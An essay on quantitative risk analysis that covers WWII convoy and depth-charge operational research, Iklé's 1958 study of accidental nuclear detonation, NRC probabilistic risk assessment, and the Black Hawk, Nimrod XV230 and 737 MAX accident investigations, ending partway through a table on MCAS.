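Blackett reached his conclusion from statistics, and another analyst explained it only afterwards, according to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League. Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, but escorts guard its perimeter. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) explain in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* that if four convoys merge into one, the area quadruples but the perimeter only doubles. The combined escorts are then twice as close together, so a U-boat trying to slip between them is half as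 likely to get through, and once inside it sinks no more ships than before. Alternatively, the navy could keep the old spacing with half the escorts and send the rest elsewhere.

In late 1942 the British fleet commander thought thirty-one ships were too many for an Arctic convoy because he worried about handling them, a problem these loss rates do not measure. Large convoys also crowd harbours. In an example from Sternhell and Thorndike, ships spend 10 days at sea on each trip, but their time in port rises from 15 days to 20. Each ship then delivers about a sixth less cargo per month, which is as bad for the war effort as losing a sixth of the fleet at once.

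### Escorts, speed and air cover

Sternhell and Thorndike compared 148 pack attacks from 1941 and 1942 by the number of escorts. Each U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had three or four escorts, 0.75 when it had about seven and 0.34 when it had about eleven. A straight line through these figures starts at 1.2 ships with no escorts and falls by about 0.075 with each escort added. It reaches zero at sixteen escorts, which Sternhell and Thorndike doubted was realistic. The comparison may understate how much escorts helped, because navies tended to send more of them where they expected more danger. It also omits any attacks that escorts prevented.

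Differences in route can distort a comparison of convoy speeds. Between August 1942 and January 1943, eastbound convoys lost 4.6 per cent of their ships at 7 knots and 1.3 per cent at 9½ knots. Westbound convoys lost 3.7 and 3.2 per cent at the same speeds, so speed seemed to make a large difference only to eastbound convoys. When the analysts plotted the routes, they found that eastbound convoys sailed further north, within reach of aircraft from Iceland. Aircraft made 40 attacks on U-boats near eastbound convoys and only 5 near westbound ones. The aircraft forced U-boats to dive, and a submerged U-boat is slow enough for an extra 2½ knots to help a convoy escape. If this explanation is right, extra speed helps a convoy more when it has air cover.

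Sternhell and Thorndike then compared only convoys on northerly routes, over a slightly different period. The slow ones lost 1.9 ships each and the fast ones 1.3, about a third fewer. They considered the sample large enough to be significant, but that is doubtful. It contains roughly 125 sinkings, which were not independent because a single pack often sank several ships. If ships typically went down in pairs, a 95 per cent range for the fast convoys' losses runs from about 42 to 113 per cent of the slow convoys' losses, so speed may have had no effect.

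The evidence for air cover is much stronger. From August to December 1942, convoys with U-boats in contact spent 38 days with air cover and had 23 ships torpedoed, or 0.60 a day. On 43 days without cover, U-boats torpedoed 75 ships, or 1.75 a day. Even if the ships were hit in pairs, the daily loss rate with cover was between 18 and 67 per cent of the rate without it. The U-boat packs were slightly larger on the days without cover, but losses per U-boat still differed by about 60 per cent. Convoys presumably lacked cover mostly when they were far from land or the weather was bad, so the two sets of days also differed in other ways.

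British researchers used almost the same figures to decide where aircraft would be most useful. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports their estimate that air cover had saved about 43 ships. They estimated that each aircraft saved 16 ships over its life, assuming it lasted 40 flights and including the ships saved when it sank a U-boat.

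### Depth charges

Aircraft attacked U-boats mainly with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater after a set delay or at a set depth. In the first two years of the war they achieved very little. The Air Ministry history says that up to August 1941 about 1 per cent of attacks definitely sank the U-boat and another 2½ per cent probably did. E. J. Williams, a physicist in the research section of Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that flew these patrols, concluded that the charges exploded too deep. (C. H. Waddington, who later ran the section, wrote an account of its work, *O.R. in World War 2*, but Law, in *Derek Law's Bibliography*, notes that security restrictions held it back at the end of the war. It appeared in 1973.)

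Aircrews normally set depth charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners based this setting on how deep a U-boat could dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion. But by the time a U-boat was that deep, the aircrew no longer knew where it was. A U-boat still on the surface was easy to aim at, but a charge exploding 100 feet below could not sink it, because the charges were lethal only within about 20 feet. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer.

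The RAF reduced the depth-charge setting to 50 feet by the end of 1941 and to 25 feet in the summer of 1942. In the second half of 1942, 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat. That was seven times the earlier rate of definite kills, or twice the earlier rate of definite and probable kills combined.

The improvement cannot be attributed to the shallower setting alone, because a more powerful explosive, Torpex, came into use in April 1942, only three months before a fuse that could fire at 25 feet. The researchers estimated that the chance of a kill rose with the cube of the lethal radius. In American figures for a larger depth charge, Torpex increased that radius from 17½ to 22 feet, which by this rule would double the chance of a kill. The historian Baxter calls the Torpex charge a "war-winning" weapon.

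According to *Attacks by Aircraft*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, 11 per cent of American attacks in the second half of 1942 sank or damaged the U-boat. In the same period, only 1 of the 39 attacks that still used the 50-foot setting did so, or 3 per cent. Four more successes among those 39 would have erased the difference. The American charges also tended to explode deeper than their setting. In tests in early 1943, those set for 25 feet exploded at about 40 feet on average.

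Researchers estimated the effects of several other adjustments:

| Change | Evidence | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charges dropped 100 feet apart instead of 36 | Calculation from photographs of attacks | Kills rise from 19 to 26% of attacks |
| More charges per attack | American attacks, July 1942 to July 1943 | 13% succeed with one to three charges, 21% with four, 34% with five to twelve |
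| More than ten practice bombs in the previous month, instead of fewer | British attacks, May to December 1943 | Good attacks rise from 51 to 65% |
| A bombsight instead of aiming by eye | 32 British attacks up to June 1944 | Kills rise by about 35% |

The estimate for spacing was a forecast. Photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight, and the researchers calculated which spacing would suit those errors. Crews had believed they usually missed by about 20 yards. The figures for more charges come from ordinary operations, in which the larger aircraft that could carry more may also have had other advantages. According to the Air Ministry history, crews sank more U-boats by eye than with a bombsight. This does not contradict the 35 per cent figure, because the history compares total sinkings without giving the number of attacks made by each method.

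The American success rate rose from 4.6 per cent in the first half of 1942 to 11 per cent in the second half, then to 25 per cent in the first seven months of 1943. The last increase came mostly from aircraft catching U-boats on the surface more often, in 52 of 150 attacks in 1943 compared with 17 of 167 in late 1942. If success against each type of target had stayed at its late-1942 level, the new mix of targets alone would have raised the overall rate to about 23 per cent. Success against fully surfaced U-boats fell slightly, from 41 to 37 per cent. Aircraft may have caught more U-boats on the surface partly because they achieved better surprise, but this also depended on what the U-boat crews chose to do.

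### Multiplying the estimates

Sternhell and Thorndike combined three of their estimates in a worked example. Ten merchant ships and one escort become ready to sail each day, and aircraft can spend a total of 12 hours a day over convoys in the danger zone. A convoy of 30 ships with three escorts could leave every three days, or a convoy of 90 with nine escorts every nine days. Fewer convoys would be at sea at any time if the larger size were used, so each would get more air cover.

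| Relative loss rate | 30 ships | 60 ships | 90 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of convoy size | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Effect of escorts per convoy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Effect of air cover per convoy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Product | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

This applies the multiplicative model from the previous section to wartime data. None of the three effects alone reduces losses by much more than two-thirds, but together they reduce them by 91 per cent. The reduction requires no extra ships, escorts or aircraft, because the three cases differ only in how the navy groups them.

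The product is less exact than it looks. The largest reduction comes from air cover, and Sternhell and Thorndike read it off curves they drew largely by judgement, with only one measured point to check them against. Their escort factor also appears to ignore the longer perimeter of a large convoy. If the perimeter grows with the square root of the number of ships, nine escorts around 90 ships are spread as thinly as about five around 30. On their own straight line, the escort factor would then be about 0.83 instead of 0.55, and the product would be 0.14, so losses would fall to about a seventh of the original rate instead of an eleventh. That is still a very large reduction, but the estimated losses are half again as high once the longer perimeter is included.

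### Other things that changed

Multiplying the estimates also assumes that each would have held under the conditions in which the others were measured. The escort figures come from 1941 and 1942, and those for air cover from five months in late 1942. Both sides changed their equipment and methods over that time. *Merchant Ship Attrition* (Buck, 1986) lists losses of 0.3 per cent for one group of Allied convoys in 1941 and 1942, 5.5 per cent for North Atlantic convoys in early 1942, and 77.8 per cent for a single convoy, TM-1, in January 1943. Buck attributes such differences to many factors, including tactics, intelligence, training, season and area.

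Codebreaking affected how many U-boats found a convoy. Lloyd and colleagues describe the winter of 1942–43 as the period when it most favoured Germany. An extra rotor in the German navy's Enigma machines had shut out British codebreakers, while the Germans were reading a British naval cipher. The figure of about one ship lost per crossing comes largely from those months, so it would be a poor forecast for other periods. The comparison between large and small convoys is more reliable, since both sailed under the same disadvantage.

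Weather also mattered. Coastal Command's researchers found that nearly 30 per cent of the U-boats still visible when attacked were in visibility of less than two miles, much more than the frequency of such weather would explain. Mist apparently hindered the U-boats' lookouts. A few misty months could therefore have raised the kill rate with no change to the aircraft.

The enemy could also change the rate deliberately. For about three months up to early August 1943, U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay surfaced by day, and the Air Ministry history credits aircraft with sinking 28, including some sunk by aircraft from Gibraltar and North Africa. On 5 August the U-boats resumed staying underwater by day. From August to October, 162 crossed the bay and three were sunk. An analyst who compared the two periods without knowing that the U-boats had changed tactics might have concluded that the aircraft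 had become much worse.

Even the finding that a large convoy loses no more ships per attack than a small one depended on German tactics. The most admired U-boat captains slipped inside a convoy and picked off individual ships at short range. Lloyd and colleagues examine two Royal Navy studies of an alternative, in which a pack would stay outside and fire long-range torpedoes at the convoy as a whole. More of these would hit in a large, dense convoy. The Germans never adopted this tactic, so the danger could not have shown up in the wartime loss figures. Lloyd and colleagues' computer simulation, calibrated to two real convoys, supports the studies' conclusion that such attacks would have sunk many more ships and undermined the case for large convoys.

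### Frequent losses and rare disasters

Analysts can use records like these to establish that a large difference exists and roughly how large it is when harm is frequent and both configurations operate in the same period against the same enemy. The evidence for air cover comes close to meeting those conditions, but the British before-and-after figures for depth charges do not.

The comparison for air cover used 98 ships torpedoed in the North Atlantic over five months. Rare disasters never happen often enough to give an analyst that many events. The analyst can instead estimate the chance of each step toward a disaster and multiply the estimates, as Sternhell and Thorndike did for sightings, approaches and torpedo hits. They calculated a ratio of one tenth for early 1942, but the recorded ratio was one fifth. They could discover this discrepancy only because ships were sinking so often, and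 there is no comparable record for checking an estimate of an accident that has never happened.

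## Calculated risk in nuclear operations

By 1958 the American armed forces had kept nuclear weapons for thirteen years without an accidental nuclear explosion, but they were about to own many more, handle them more often and keep them at higher readiness. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examined how these changes would affect the risk. Iklé wrote the memorandum with Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.

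### An accident-free record

Iklé treated all three trends as reasons to expect more risk. More weapons and more handling create more occasions for something to go wrong, and higher readiness can make each occasion more dangerous. As a simple product,

expected accidents per year = N × h × p

where N is the number of weapons, h is how often crews handle each one in a year, and p is the chance of an accident per handling. If N triples, h quadruples and p doubles, the forces should expect 24 times as many accidents, even if no crew has become careless.

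A clean record puts some limit on p. After *n* handlings without an accident, p could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, since at that value there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no accidents. Suppose crews have safely handled 1,000 weapons ten times a year for ten years, or 100,000 handlings in all. The chance of an accident could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 per handling. If the forces then acquire 5,000 weapons and handle each one 40 times a year, the same chance would produce an average of six accidents a year.

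This calculation assumes that the new handling resembles the old. Iklé argued that an accident-free record under old practices could not show that new ones were safe. With some early bombs, crews kept a capsule of nuclear material outside the weapon during most operations, so an accidental explosion of the conventional explosive could not set off a nuclear one. Any number of safe journeys in that configuration would be little evidence that a bomb with the nuclear material sealed inside was safe.

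People also disagreed about how to interpret near misses. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* described two schools of thought in 1962. One held that the military had made its weapons fail-safe, while the other pointed to some 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. That record could reflect strong safeguards or luck. To tell which, an analyst has to find out how many safeguards were still working in each case. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recommends studying close calls when the event itself is too rare to count, and lists thirteen involving accidental or unauthorised detonation.

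The memorandum proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from detonating until they detect the conditions of real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch. Sensors mainly guard against accidents, while locks also guard against the people holding the weapon. Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had once had no safety locks and that a single airman with access might have set one off.

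In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The armed forces also adopted two-person rules, which forbid anyone to be alone with a weapon. Both measures reduced hazard by changing permissions, so that someone who could reach a weapon could no longer use it alone. Iklé's memorandum was probably not the only reason for them, since it was part of a broader debate.

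### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Reactor engineers, like the wartime convoy analysts, multiply estimates for the steps that lead to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this probabilistic risk assessment. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), defines the method as a quantitative assessment of scenarios that end in harm and of how often they occur. The harm is usually core damage, which happens when the fuel overheats badly. The core damage frequency is a hazard rate, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

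Analysts begin with an event tree. It starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of normal cooling, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that scenario.

A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the component failures that could cause it. It joins them with AND where several must occur together and OR where any one is enough. Software can then list the tree's minimal cut sets. Each is a set of failures that together defeat the safeguard, but would not if any one of them were missing.

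Take a simplified reactor that loses normal cooling once in ten years. Two backup pumps, A and B, can each cool the core without the other. Each fails to start one time in a hundred, and the power supply they share, C, fails one time in 10,000. If the backup fails, the crew tries to restore cooling by hand and fails one time in ten. The minimal cut sets for the backup are {A, B} and {C}, so the core damage frequency is roughly

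0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001) × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

or two in a million. Engineers now want to take the pumps out of service for repair.

| Pumps out of service | Minimal cut sets for the backup | Chance that the backup fails | Core damage frequency per year | Compared with both pumps available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {A, B}, {C} | 0.0002 | 2 in a million | 1 |
| A | {B}, {C} | 0.0101 | 101 in a million | About 50 times |
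| B | {A}, {C} | 0.0101 | 101 in a million | About 50 times |
| A and B | The backup has already failed | 1 | 10,000 in a million | 5,000 times |

A repair lasts only a few days, so even fifty times the normal rate adds little risk. Three days without pump A add about 0.8 in a million to the probability of core damage, and three days without pump B add the same. Repairing one pump after the other therefore adds about 1.6 in a million. Repairing both during the same three days adds 82 in a million, about fifty times as much for the same work. Two managers who each approve one outage could both be right about their own pump and still leave both pumps out at once.

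Ranking components by importance doesn't reveal the problem, because A and B would have the same rank. The NRC warns that such rankings apply to individual contributors, not to combinations of them.

Real plant models contain so many cut sets that analysts drop the rarest. The NRC wants the remaining ones to account for at least 95 per cent of the core damage frequency, which may require a cut-off between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, or lower. But a cut set that is negligible in the normal configuration can matter in another. Suppose an event that occurs once in ten years damages the core only if three components then fail, each with a probability of one in a thousand. This combination would damage the core once in ten billion years on average, so analysts might reasonably drop the cut set. If two of the three components are already out of service, the average rises to once in 10,000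 years.

### Temporary configurations

American rules require operators to consider combined outages. Paragraph (a)(4) of the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires a plant's operator, before starting maintenance, to assess and manage the increase in risk that may result. An assessment of the example plant should therefore show that A is already disassembled before anyone opens B.

Many plants use a risk monitor, a program linked to the plant's risk model. Staff enter which equipment is out of service, and the program calculates the core damage frequency for that configuration. If one component went out of service on Monday and is still out, a planner who proposes to take out another on Tuesday gets a result for both outages together. The accuracy of the result depends on staff entering every outage and on the model still matching the plant.

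When the NRC allows a plant to leave equipment out of service for longer on the basis of calculated risk, it also expects the plant to have a configuration risk management programme. The operator must examine the plant's configuration before voluntarily taking the equipment out of service. For example, permission to have one of two pumps out for two weeks is safer if it depends on the state of the other.

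### Limits on permanent changes

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's licensing basis that need the regulator's approval, such as testing a group of valves less often. The NRC first issued it in 1998, and the January 2018 revision is the latest on the NRC list of guides. The guide limits how much a change may add to core damage frequency and to large early release frequency, which is the frequency of accidents in which radioactive material escapes before measures such as evacuation can protect people nearby.

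| Response to the proposed change | Added core damage frequency per reactor-year | Added large early release frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC will consider it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for large early release | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
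| NRC would not normally consider it | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ |

These limits come from a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can use a risk model to estimate how far a plant is from a limit, but not to decide where the limit should be. The NRC's safety goals limit the risk from a reactor to 0.1 per cent of the other risks that people face. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes, but does not endorse, an earlier and looser standard proposed by weapons planners, under which accidental detonations could kill about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes.

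The limits apply to each application separately, so a hundred changes that each added just under 10⁻⁶ could together add nearly 10⁻⁴. The NRC considers medium-sized increases only at plants whose entire total is below 10⁻⁴. Each of the hundred changes would fall in the smallest category, for which the operator normally doesn't have to calculate the total.

This is why the NRC also asks for the cumulative effect. Ideally, the model for a new application already includes every earlier change. Where it doesn't, the operator should submit the effect of all changes that have gone to the NRC for approval but are not yet in the model. For each change, the record should include the calculated change in risk, the equipment and procedures affected, and any qualitative arguments and compensating measures that helped justify it. The NRC admits that synergistic effects are sometimes difficult to model,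 but a reviewer can use the list of affected equipment to look for them.

If an application comes close to the limits, the operator should also report the trend in core damage frequency and the cumulative effect of previous changes. Decreases count as well as increases, so a plant can get credit for installing an extra generator.

Operators may submit several changes as one package, but the NRC restricts how they can offset risks within it. They should not offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. If any change in the package raises risk, the package should not create significant new cut sets. An operator who later modifies part of an approved package has to check whether the rest is still acceptable. Otherwise, an operator could get a risky change approved by including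 a compensating measure, then remove that measure a few years later as a minor simplification.

The guide does not cover changes that another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets operators make without NRC approval. These changes should enter the calculation when analysts update the model to match the plant, but they are not on the list of changes awaiting inclusion. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) endorsed an industry method that uses risk information as an alternative to that rule's criteria. The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further and let operators use calculated risk to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" under the rule. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) still described it as a proposed rule in August. If operators judge more of their own changes by calculation,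 an out-of-date model could mislead them about many changes in succession.

### Missing scenarios and human action

A risk model includes only the scenarios that someone has identified and analysed. The NRC concedes that the amount of risk it leaves out is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. One example the NRC gives is the influence of organisational performance, which analysts cannot yet assess explicitly. A plant whose managers discourage bad news could therefore have the same calculated risk as one whose managers welcome it.

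For known gaps in a risk model, the NRC suggests designing the change to avoid them. For instance, if the model omits accidents during shutdown, the operator can propose a change that has no effect during shutdown. For unknown gaps, the NRC relies on defence in depth, which means the plant must keep several layers of protection even if, according to the calculation, it could do without one. The NRC is admitting that the calculation isn't sufficient, but this is a sensible way to use a calculation that may have left something out.

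Human action is a related difficulty because analysts disagree about how to model it. In the example, the crew fails to restore cooling one time in ten. If the true figure is one in two, every core damage frequency in the table is five times higher. The figure may also depend on the configuration, because the people who should restore cooling may be busy repairing the pumps. The NRC asks operators to list the human actions that affect an application, with their assumed error probabilities, and to watch for drawbacks outside the calculation, such as extra work for control room staff. A reviewer can then challenge the figure, but may not have a much better one.

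### Software and shared causes

Suppose that engineers replace the separate controls of the two pumps with two copies of one program, which has a fault that stops both pumps one time in a thousand. In tests of either pump alone, the failure rate would rise only from about 1 to 1.1 per cent, but core damage frequency would rise sixfold, from 2 to 12 in a million. The shared program creates the same weakness as a login service shared by several barriers.

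Analysts can add the shared fault to the tree as another cut set, but they need a probability for it. Software fails under conditions that its designers handled wrongly, not from wear as a pump does, so identical copies are likely to fail together. To show that such a failure happens less than once in a thousand demands, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for Iklé's accident-free record. Using two different designs makes a shared failure less likely, although designers working independently can make similar mistakes.

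A change in procedure can also be a shared cause of failure. The NRC says its main concern after approval is that changes affecting a large class of equipment could together cause more failures than expected, including simultaneous ones. If a plant starts testing all its valves half as often, the same undetected fault may develop in many of them. Where the uncertainty is high, the NRC expects plants to introduce the change more slowly and in phases, so that problems have time to appear in some of the equipment before the change reaches the rest.

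### False precision

A core damage frequency of two in a million per year looks like a measurement, but it depends on judgements about pumps, people and programs. Even correct average failure rates can give the wrong answer if analysts combine them carelessly. Suppose they don't know whether pumps of this type fail 0.2 or 1.8 per cent of the time, and consider the two equally likely. The average is 1 per cent, and squaring it gives a joint failure probability of 0.0001. But the same uncertainty applies to both pumps, so the analysts should square each possible value first and then take the average:

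(0.002² + 0.018²) / 2 = 0.000164

The correct result is 64 per cent higher, even with no shared power supply or software. The NRC requires analysts to account for this correlation unless they can show that it is unimportant to the decision.

The NRC describes its numerical limits as indicative and the lines between its categories as deliberately blurry. Operators should test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the decision, and the regulator considers engineering margins alongside the calculation. This approach addresses the criticism of false precision fairly well, as long as decision-makers do not treat 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ as safe and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ as unsafe.

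Comparisons between configurations are often more reliable than totals, because some errors change both risks by the same factor. If the crew in the example fails one time in two instead of one time in ten, having both pumps out is still 5,000 times as dangerous as having both available. But the hidden software fault would reduce that ratio to about 830, because it makes the normal configuration riskier but has no effect when both pumps are already out. The NRC's limits also apply to the absolute increase in risk, which an error in the crew's failure rate would still change.

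Accidents are too rare to provide much of a check on calculated risk. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance of ten years without core damage at any of them would be about 90 per cent. At a tenth of that frequency, it would be 99 per cent. Pumps and valves fail often enough to provide better data. The NRC therefore expects operators to monitor equipment after a change and compare its performance with the assumptions that justified the change.

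## What accident investigations found

Risk analysts can include only the accident scenarios that somebody has thought of. Accident investigators start from an accident that has happened and work backwards through orders, drawings and emails to find the changes that made it possible. They have done this in detail for two American helicopters that American fighters shot down in 1994, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. In each case, people made changes for ordinary reasons, and some of those changes became dangerous only because of other changes.

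### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies into it. Controllers tracked both from an AWACS, a radar aircraft. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks in the zone, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that the operation had until then flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

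The F-15 pilots had five ways to identify a friendly helicopter: the day's flight schedule, an electronic identification signal, the AWACS controllers, direct radio contact and their own eyes. By April 1994 all five had become less reliable. The table combines GAO's findings with those of Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

| Change | When | Why it seemed reasonable | Effect, given the other changes |
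|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders abolished the post that linked the Army's helicopter staff to the air staff, and left the operations plan as it was | After September 1991 | The mission had changed | Nobody had the job of noticing when Army and Air Force practice diverged |
| Helicopters gained permission to enter the zone before fighters had searched it | Before April 1994 | They flew very often to Zakhu, just inside the zone | The first fighters of the day could meet friendly helicopters, and nobody told the fighter pilots |
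| Planners listed helicopter flights "as required", without times | Usual practice by 1994 | Army missions changed from day to day | F-15 pilots could not look up who would be there |
| The Air Force gave its fighters anti-jamming radios, while the helicopters kept older ones | Before October 1993 | Each service updated its own equipment | Helicopters stayed on another frequency and could not hear the fighters |
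| Helicopter crews kept the identification code for outside the zone when they flew inside it | Usual practice by 1994 | Nobody had told them it was wrong | Disputed |
| One AWACS controller kept charge of helicopters instead of handing them to the controller for the zone | Probably by degrees | They usually stayed near the border, and only briefly | The controller who guided the F-15s was not following the helicopters |
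| Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings | For this operation | They had long distances to cover | They looked more like Iraqi helicopters, which carried weapons there |

One safety measure failed because it depended on another that nobody had taken. Staff kept the helicopters on a separate frequency because the helicopters' older radios could not work in the fighters' anti-jamming mode. That was safe only if F-15 pilots switched the mode off when they needed to talk to a helicopter. They had orders to do this for several types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. Leveson and colleagues cite testimony that in October 1993 helicopter pilots complained about fighters repeatedly locking radar onto them and asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopters got new radios after the shootdown.

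The controllers' habit of not handing helicopters over worked as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew on from Zakhu towards Irbil, deep in the zone, through mountains that hid them from radar. Their controller thought they were still near the border. The AWACS crew was on its first day together and had done one simulator session instead of the required two. Its commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified, according to the accident board president's opinion, which GAO reprints. Commanders had expected new crews to be unfamiliar with local practice and had sent experienced staff along to help, but one of them was taking a break and another was asleep.

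The F-15 pilots reported the unknown aircraft twice. The controllers had information about friendly aircraft in that area on their screens, but none of them passed it on. Each pilot then flew past once and looked for two to four seconds. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. His wingman radioed "tally two" and later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The photographs of Army helicopters that the pilots had seen in training were all taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra tanks.

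Rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot may fire, should have slowed the decision to fire. The board president found that some aircrews' understanding of them had become over-simplified. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Secretary of the Air Force as writing in 1993 that briefings before each mission were enough and that crews needed no special training.

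The earlier changes made a mistaken identification much more likely, but the pilots also chose to fire without checking it. They did not contact the officer on the AWACS who had authority to stop them, although a standing order required them to. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he told them to break off an interception. Officials told GAO that F-15 crews in the operation lacked discipline, and that the pilots may have hurried because F-16s from a rival squadron were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The mission director said the F-15s had time to go back to Turkish airspace, refuel and return to intercept the helicopters.

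The wrong identification code, one of the items in the table, may have had no effect. The board president concluded that it had prevented the helicopters' equipment from answering the F-15s. A later Air Force analysis found that, on some of the identification attempts the pilots described, the F-15s should have received an answer whatever the code. Nobody has established why they did not.

The operation's clean record over 50,000 hours was weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because aeroplanes flew most of those hours. Helicopters made about 1,400 flights in the zone over three years. Even if all those flights had been alike, 1,400 without a shootdown would be consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 470 per flight. Only a few can have resembled the flight on 14 April, which went deep into the zone ahead of the fighters under a new AWACS crew.

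### Nimrod XV230

Engineers' drawings showed the changes to the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss for the government. In his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blamed design flaws from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

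About 1969 the manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, which let the crew start one engine with hot air from another. The duct passed through a bay next to a fuel tank, but it was hot mainly while engines were starting. About ten years later, the aircraft carried more electronics, so British Aerospace added a conditioning pack for cooling. The pack drew its air through the duct, which therefore stayed hot for much longer. About 1989 the company made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent, after an urgent temporary installation for the Falklands War. Refuelling in flight let the aircraft patrol for longer, but if a tank overflowed, fuel could run along the outside of the fuselage and get into the bay.

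Invented figures illustrate how the changes combined. Suppose that fuel originally reached the bay on one flight in 10,000 and that the duct was hot for 2 per cent of each flight. The two would coincide on about 2 flights in a million. If the conditioning pack keeps the duct hot for half of each flight, the rate rises to 50 in a million. If refuelling instead makes fuel in the bay ten times as likely, the rate rises to 20. With both changes, it rises to 500. The pack therefore adds 48 dangerous flights per million to an aircraft that cannot refuel in the air, and 480 to one that can. An engineer's estimate of the pack's risk could have been correct in 1979 and ten times too low by 1989.

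After ignition, little could prevent a disaster. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that that part of the aircraft had no fire protection and the crew could not reach it.

The role of the 1989 change is less certain than that of the other two. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, but Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his view that a leaking fuel coupling remained a realistic possibility. Fuel from such a leak could have reached the hot duct even in an aircraft that had never refuelled in flight.

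The people responsible for the Nimrod had a chance to assess the whole aircraft shortly before the accident, when they prepared a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They worked on it from April 2001 to March 2005 and spent more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave concluded that it "missed the key dangers", as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

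Most of that record came from other configurations. When work on the safety case began, the fleet had spent about ten years without the conditioning pack and another ten without permanent refuelling equipment, so only about twelve years of flying applied to the aircraft as it then was. There was also a warning in November 2004, while that work was still going on, when a duct to the conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. After the loss of XV230, the RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, and in 2009 the Ministry of Defence listed this among its safety improvements.

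### The Boeing 737 MAX

The important changes on the 737 MAX were to one piece of software, and most came before airlines had the aircraft. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 with larger, more efficient engines, partly to compete with a new Airbus. The engines sat further forward than on older 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves part of the tail to bring the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, is the main congressional account of what followed. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the American and nine other aviation authorities, had examined how regulators approved the aircraft.

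| | MCAS as first designed | MCAS as airlines received it |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | In extreme manoeuvres at high speed | Also at low speed |
| What triggers it | A high nose angle and a high g-force, from separate sensors | A high nose angle, from one sensor |
| Largest single movement of the tail | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

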